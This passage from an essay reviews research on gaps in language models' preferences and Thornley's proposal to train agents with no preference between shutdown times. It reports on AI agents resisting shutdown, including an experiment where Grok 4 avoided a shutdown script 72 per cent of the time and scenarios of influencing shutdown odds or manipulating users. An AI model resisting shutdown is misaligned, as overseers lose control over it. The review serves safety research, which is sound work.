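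Ajayi and colleagues treat each failure as incoherence. But maximality permits a model to pick an outcome over some statement B, and then B over a better version of the outcome, if it has a gap between B and both versions. The results would depend on how it breaks ties, as these invented win rates show:

| The model's attitude to B | Win rates for versions 1 to 7 (%) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between B and version 4 | 0, 0, 0, 50, 100, 100, 100 | Yes |
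| Gap between B and versions 3 to 5, always answers "A" | 0, 0, 50, 50, 50, 100, 100 | Yes |
| Gap between B and versions 3 to 5, wording breaks ties | 0, 0, 100, 0, 100, 100, 100 | No |
| Strong preference for B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

Three consecutive win rates of 50% would be good evidence of a gap, because a fixed threshold for noticing differences could explain at most two if the model can notice each step. Such runs are probably rare, though, because Ajayi and colleagues found that most win rates were near 0% or 100%.

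That leaves the pattern in the third row, which could come from a gap, ordinary noise or sensitivity to wording. The location of the reversals would help distinguish these explanations. If there is a gap, the reversals should occur only in a middle range, with consistent losses below it and consistent wins above it.

Opus 4.6's average win rate hardly changed from the worst versions to the best, even though the model ranked versions of the same outcome correctly about 98 per cent of the time. This may reflect insensitivity to sweetening, but the average would also be flat if the model strongly preferred some of the 30 statements to every version, and every version to the other statements. To tell these apart, one would have to sort the flat curves by height, since only those near 50 per cent suggest a gap.

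Pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 38 per cent of the time on personal freedom and 68 per cent on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training texts contain more disagreement about some subjects than others, and gaps might well appear on the more disputed subjects. The comparison uses only three outcomes about personal freedom and four about life and species, so I would not conclude much from it.

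### Permission to decline

Other experiments let the model avoid choosing. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through dilemmas where the values conflict. In one version of each task, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

Many models gave neutral answers when they could. On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ran from 48.2 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral almost every time, while Llama models mostly still chose an option. This is strong evidence that forced choice hides something, but it isn't clear that it hides gaps. Even an agent that could rank every particular case could sensibly answer "depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.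 The same answer is better evidence of a gap in a dilemma that supplies the particulars, but even there a model may have learned in training that "it depends" is a suitable reply to moral questions. The models also faced no penalty for declining, whereas people in Gerasimou's gift-card experiment had to pay to put off a decision.

The neutral answers carried information. When Mahajan and colleagues dropped them from the abstract questions, the remaining answers matched the models' choices in the forced version of the dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings of values rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell close to zero or below for many models, because few choices remained to compare.

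Models don't always make much use of an option to decline. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) asked 13 models which of two conflicting sources they believed and let them decline to choose. Most of them rarely declined, and 11 of the 13 ranked the types of source exactly as they had under forced choice. The experiment tested belief rather than preference, but it suggests that the high rates of neutrality depend partly on what models are asked about.

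A better questionnaire would separate the reasons for declining to choose. Flanigan and Si's *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does this in a formal model of people's judgments. In the model, someone who must choose between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers is conflicted because two strong priorities oppose each other, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent because no priority is at stake. In simulations, considerably fewer questions were needed to learn people's preferences when they could report indecision. Offering a language model "conflicted" and "indifferent" as answers instead of "Depends" would come closer to distinguishing a gap from indifference.

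Some tests count declining to choose as a defect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the labels on the menu. This penalizes a model for writing "I can't rank these" but gives a perfect score to one that picks labels at random. Chawla and colleagues likewise discard any answer that doesn't name one of the two items, which may remove some of the best evidence of gaps. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests completeness together with transitivity, continuity and independence, and finds that models comply more when they reason first. Its overall score pools the four axioms, so it doesn't show that reasoning closes gaps.

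### Stability across wordings

If a preference is a disposition to rank two options the same way under all ordinary descriptions, stability matters as much as decisiveness. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with different labels and phrasings, and in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these conditions.

But such a correlation mostly reflects the easy comparisons. A model can rank an asteroid strike below a kayak in every language while its ranking of a kayak and a horse varies between languages. Buchanan and Foster found roughly this with twelve models choosing among investments. Moving an option to another place on the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly a model favored one investment over another, but seldom changed which one it favored unless the two were nearly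 tied. An observer would look for gaps in these close pairs, so wording can create or hide the evidence for them.

### Gaps in other people's rankings

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models identify when someone else's preferences leave a question open. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B a description of an agent's ranking and asked questions about it, only some of which had answers that followed from the description.

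Suppose an agent ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst. This ranking doesn't determine whether the agent prefers the bundle of a and d to the bundle of b and c, since the first bundle has both the best and the worst item. All four models nearly always answered anyway, choosing the bundle with the best single item. They did so even when the other bundle had 20 items and the favored one had only 1, and their answers rarely mentioned that this choice assumed a rule. In general, the models were far less accurate on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, with accuracy close to zero in several settings.

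The models erred in different directions. Given a list of pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to declare two items incomparable when a longer chain of comparisons connected them. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped Gemini recognize open questions but led Claude to choose that answer for questions that had a solution.

These results do not measure the models' own preferences, and how well a model reasons about other agents' gaps does not show whether it has gaps itself. The study does give a reason to distrust a model's description of itself. A model that supplies a missing rule for someone else without saying so might do the same when asked how it ranks K and N. Its confident answer would then be based on a rule it had just made up, though nobody has shown that this happens.

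### Outcomes no model could choose

*Utility Engineering* includes several outcomes that no model had ever been able to bring about by choosing, such as becoming Google's chief technology officer or AIs gaining the right to own property. Models gave fairly orderly answers in forced choices that described such outcomes, which is some evidence about how they treat options they have never encountered. But the models had presumably read about companies and property rights, so the answers are not evidence about possibilities they had never represented.

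The success in predicting held-out choices has limited relevance to new outcomes, because Mazeika and colleagues held out comparisons between outcomes and fitted each outcome's utility from its other comparisons. An outcome that appears in no comparison has no fitted utility. They also trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it reads the description. In the larger models, the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to choices. Probes are more promising for developers because they could be applied to entirely new outcomes. But a probe always returns a number, so it ranks outcomes even if the model has no ranking of them.

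Ajayi and colleagues used graded outcomes, which are closer to what the laboratory developers need because they test whether a preference carries over to an altered option. A model's choices about some versions helped predict its choices about others. The pass rates suggest that a much better N would probably do better against K, but a slightly better one might not.

All these answers are about hypothetical outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman give some reason to doubt that models act on them. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. When judges compared work done for an outcome the model had ranked high with work done for one it had ranked low, they preferred the former 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the model was simply urged to do well, judges preferred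 its work 76.8 per cent of the time. Writing quality is an indirect measure, and a model might try equally hard for any outcome while still choosing among outcomes as it said it would. Still, a ranking that appears only in answers to questions is weak evidence of a general disposition.

The laboratory AI's developers could write seven versions of N and ask the AI to compare each with K ten times in each order, for a total of 140 questions. They could allow "equally good" and "I can't rank them" as separate answers. To learn how far to trust the results, they could first ask the same questions about a single afternoon's schedule, and then let the AI choose who draws it up.

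## Training AI agents to lack certain preferences

Researchers have looked for gaps that training accidentally left in language models' preferences. Elliott Thornley wants developers to create such gaps deliberately. He argues that an AI agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would not use any resources to stop people from switching it off.

### Why a useful agent cares about its shutdown button

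Suppose the staff can press a button on Friday that shuts the laboratory AI down. If nobody presses it, the AI runs for another week. The AI can leave the button alone, press it, or do something that makes a press less likely. In 2024 Thornley proved two results about agents in this position. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the conditions for the first:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
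- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a lottery it likes better.
- It doesn't care about moving probability between lotteries it finds equally good.
- It predicts its later choices and works backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

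*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* summarizes the second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these two preferences. The result depends on the agent's preferences being complete. If the laboratory AI has complete preferences and doesn't prefer either shutdown date, it must be indifferent between them, so any improvement to one date would make it prefer that date. The prospect of one more finished experiment in the second week would then give it a reason to block the button. An AI that ignored all such improvements would not be very useful in a laboratory.

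### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore gives up completeness. He calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

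A laboratory AI that satisfied POST would prefer nine finished experiments in two weeks to eight in two weeks. It would have no preference between nine in two weeks and four in one week, even if the four became forty. This lack of preference would remain however much either option was improved, whereas the lack of preference between following approved plans (K) and doing its own scheduling (N) ended once N's results were good enough. It also divides the options into the separate groups that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

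Thornley defines preference by behavior, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This raises the worry that an agent that lacks some preferences will also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it.

Thornley answers that an agent at work never knows exactly when people will shut it down. Resisting only changes the odds, and usually requires the agent to give something up. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a test question with this structure, in which a language model drafting a mayor's speech can spend time making a late shutdown more likely.

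| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score will influence the odds of shutdown. But leaving those odds alone gives a better speech no matter when shutdown comes. An agent is neutral, in Thornley's sense, if it always chooses the option that is better for some shutdown time and at least as good for every other.

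He also derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The agent acts as if it were certain that it can't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. Suppose an action would raise the speech's score by three points if shutdown came early and lower it by one if shutdown came late. Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the agent takes the action, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ and gives the two lengths equal, fixed weight does take it, because it gains one point on average.

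### From POST to neutrality

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) begin their derivation by showing that an agent satisfying POST should have no preference between lotteries with no length in common. This follows from negative dominance, because the agent prefers no outcome of either lottery to any outcome of the other.

Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder. In the table, three states of the world are equally likely, and the agent wants money for its user.

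| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each lottery is better than the next in two of the three states, and F is better than A in the same way. In the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the outcomes. Thornley and colleagues assume that if the agent had preferences between any lotteries that only partly share their lengths, it would have them in cases as clear as these. Here an advantage in two states out of three counts as clear, though the condition allows a stricter threshold. The agent would then prefer A to B, B to C, and so on, and F to A. To avoid this cycle, it must have no preferences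 between such lotteries.

The next premise is that an agent with no preference between two lotteries won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did to a person who freely chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. Together with the earlier steps, this premise implies neutrality. A neutral agent that follows maximality never resists shutdown if resisting always requires giving something up.

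Neutrality is a substantial addition to the theory of gaps, because it conflicts with independence. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of a short run scoring 4 and a long run scoring 9, and another gives a 10 per cent chance of a short run scoring 3 and a 90 per cent chance of a long run scoring 9. A neutral agent prefers the first gamble, which is better if the run is short and equally good if it is long. Both gambles include a 50 per cent chance of the long run, and independence requires the agent to keep its preference when we remove that shared part. The agent must then prefer a certain short run scoring 4 to a 20 per cent chance of a short run scoring 3 and an 80 per cent chance of the long run. But these options only partly share their lengths, so the agent is supposed to have no preference between them.

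The sets of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues studied therefore can't represent such a neutral agent. An agent that satisfied POST but kept independence could have a preferential gap between the two options for the mayor's speech, and maximality would then allow it to influence its shutdown. Whether this approach works depends on whether trained agents really do refuse to give anything up to shift the odds, which needs to be tested experimentally.

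### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids. Each grid contained a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could choose a short run or a long one. The agent played many rounds on the same grid, and its reward in round i was

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

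With two lengths, the first factor is 1 in the first round. After ten short runs in a row, it is about 0.59 for another short run and 1.69 for a long one. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that it does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as many coins as possible in either case.

Neutrality is measured by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two possible lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

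Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on many grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. In the later version, they also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices. Each choice offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. In the table, "ordinary" grid agents were trained with a normal reward, and "ordinary" language models received no extra training.

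| System | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Network trained with PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The new reward made the networks more useful on unfamiliar grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

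Dividing by m requires developers to know the best possible result at each length, which they often won't, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without that division. Those agents' neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth anywhere from a tenth of the other to ten times as much. This threshold is loose, since an agent that picks the same length 89 per cent of the time has a neutrality of about 0.5.

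### Options outside the training set

The gap carried over to new grids better when training was more varied. After a shortened run with PPO, networks trained on only 34 grids had a neutrality of 0.52 on new grids. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies, for 976 grids in all, raised this to 0.81. The language models did better still on 500 questions about kinds of task absent from their training, though these questions had the same format as the training questions.

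Questions like the one about the mayor's speech are a harder test because this training included no choices between lotteries. Before training, Qwen gave the answer that influences shutdown an average probability of 0.62, and Llama gave it 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Influencing shutdown was the more likely answer on more than half of the questions before training and on almost none afterwards.

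This is evidence that training a model to lack a preference between run lengths also makes it less willing to give something up for a longer run. The result still falls well short of neutrality, which would require a zero probability of influencing shutdown. A model that influences shutdown 30 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten separate opportunities.

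Cullen and colleagues also varied how influencing shutdown affected the result. The trained Qwen favored influencing shutdown when doing so improved the result at every length, was close to evenly split when it didn't change the result, and weakly disfavored it when it made the result worse. Thornley's theory predicts this pattern, but the even split is a problem if an AI finds a way to avoid shutdown without making its results worse. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its work at every length, so it may instead have learned to dislike one kind of answer.

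### A gap or a habit of choosing at random

On Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Cullen and colleagues point out that the other common behavioral test, whether the agent keeps the status quo, fails in choices that have no status quo. But random choice could also come from indifference, so Thornley and colleagues use the sweetening test to show that their agents have preferential gaps instead. One agent chose at random between a long run with a coin worth 2 and a short run with a coin worth 1. Another chose at random when both coins were worth 1. Agents prefer the larger coin when the length is the same, so indifference couldn't explain both results if they came from one agent, as the test requires. However, these were separate agents, each trained on its own grid.

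An early experiment by Cullen and colleagues comes closer. They trained one language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 1,000 new questions in which the long run's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short run's. It chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, with an average neutrality of 0.97, and never took the worse coin for a given length. Differences in value hardly affected its choice of length, as one would expect if it had a preferential gap.

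The model's explanations don't show any such attitude. In one case where it pressed the button, it wrote that "it is optimal to press the button". When it didn't press, it wrote that pressing would bring no "immediate advantage". It gave each answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. The model seems to have learned to vary its answers and then justify whichever one it gave.

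A habit of that kind could still be enough for safety if it persisted when following it had a downside. The same early model influenced a human overseer in 47 per cent of 100 test questions, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained with the ordinary reward. But a model that had learned to answer at random would score about 50 per cent. The later results are stronger because both models ended well below 50 per cent. They still come from measuring the probability of each answer, with no reasoning beforehand. A model that reasons first might come to prefer the longer run, which these experiments don't test.

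### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once people ask it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them, which violates the theorem's last condition.

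This is a good reason not to infer from the theorem alone that useful agents will resist shutdown. It is a weaker objection to training agents to have preferential gaps, because Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for agents that turn out not to care about people's wishes. Whether developers need the safeguard depends on how likely such agents are, which can't be inferred from the theorem.

Thorstad's other objection is that neutral agents perform badly whenever more time would help. In one training question for the language models, a policy memo scores 7 in the shorter run and 10 in the longer one. A neutral model chooses each run half the time and averages 8.5, while an ordinary model gets 10. Both still count as fully useful, because the measure compares each result with the best available at the same length. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could be better by any amount.

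Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that agents satisfying Neutrality+ would still work well, since they pursue their goals as if they could not affect when they are shut down. This seems a reasonable answer when people decide how long the system runs, but it doesn't help when they want the agent to judge whether a task is worth another week of work.

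Instilling POST reliably may also be as hard as giving an agent the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can observe how long a run lasted and the condition is simple. Nobody has yet compared the two.

A more serious limit for laboratory developers is that POST doesn't restrict preferences between options of the same length. An AI could satisfy it and still strictly prefer N to K. If controlling the schedule or creating other agents improved its results at every length, it would do so, even if this also made it harder to shut down. Defenders reply that exact copies would share the original's preference gaps, and that the AI wouldn't use extra resources to make them in secret.

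### Strict priority instead of a gap

Thorstad's hopeful view of requests depends on an AI treating what people ask for as good evidence of what they want. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show how training data can undermine this. In their model, a robot can act at once, defer to a person or do nothing. If it defers, she can switch it off. Only she knows her utilities, and the robot learns about them from the preferences she states.

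If the person supervising a robot is fully rational, the robot always does best to stay under her supervision. If she isn't, it will stay there only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what she wants. Suppose the developers make her choose between two options, K and N, that she can't compare. She may pick K on Monday and N on Thursday. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the reversal as a mistake, and so may have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must allow for gaps in *people's* preferences.

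To address the shutdown problem itself, they give shutdown instructions strict priority rather than using gaps. The robot compares its options by obedience first, and considers the task only when options tie on obedience. If it instead added the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task could outweigh obedience. With a penalty of 100 points for evading shutdown, for example, the robot would evade it to gain 101 points from the task.

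Such a ranking can be complete, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Obeying with one finished experiment ranks below obeying with ten and above disobeying. But no lottery between obeying with ten and disobeying is exactly as good as obeying with one, because any chance of disobedience makes the lottery worse.

| | Gaps between lengths | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom it gives up | Completeness | Continuity |
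| Why the agent allows shutdown | Resisting has a cost and brings nothing it prefers | Obeying comes before every other aim |
| What developers must recognize in training | How long the run lasted | Whether an action evades an instruction |
| Where it may fail | Resisting is free, or a side effect of useful work | Tiny risks of disobedience override the task |

Giving strict priority to shutdown instructions creates a serious practical problem. If starting an experiment raised the chance of missing an instruction by one in a billion, the AI would have to forgo the experiment. Strict priority may also be difficult to train. Benavoli and colleagues admit that a robot can't easily use preference data to learn that a shutdown instruction changes what the person prefers. Thornley also points out that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on human wishes. For example, an AI that delays shutdown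 by manipulating a user is resisting it, but delaying shutdown by satisfying the user doesn't count as resistance.

Stating the priority in the prompt already has some effect. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model solving math problems learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown script. Grok 4 avoided shutdown 72 per cent of the time even when the prompt told it to comply. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the figure was 2 per cent, though a model that gave shutdown strict priority would never have avoided it.

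The approaches also differ when an AI has already taken control. Suppose the laboratory AI does its own scheduling, and the staff ask for the schedule back without shutting the AI down. Strict priority could cover that request too, if the developers had included it among the instructions that come first. An AI trained only to have preferential gaps between lengths would decide whether to hand the schedule back based on its other preferences, which this training does not determine.
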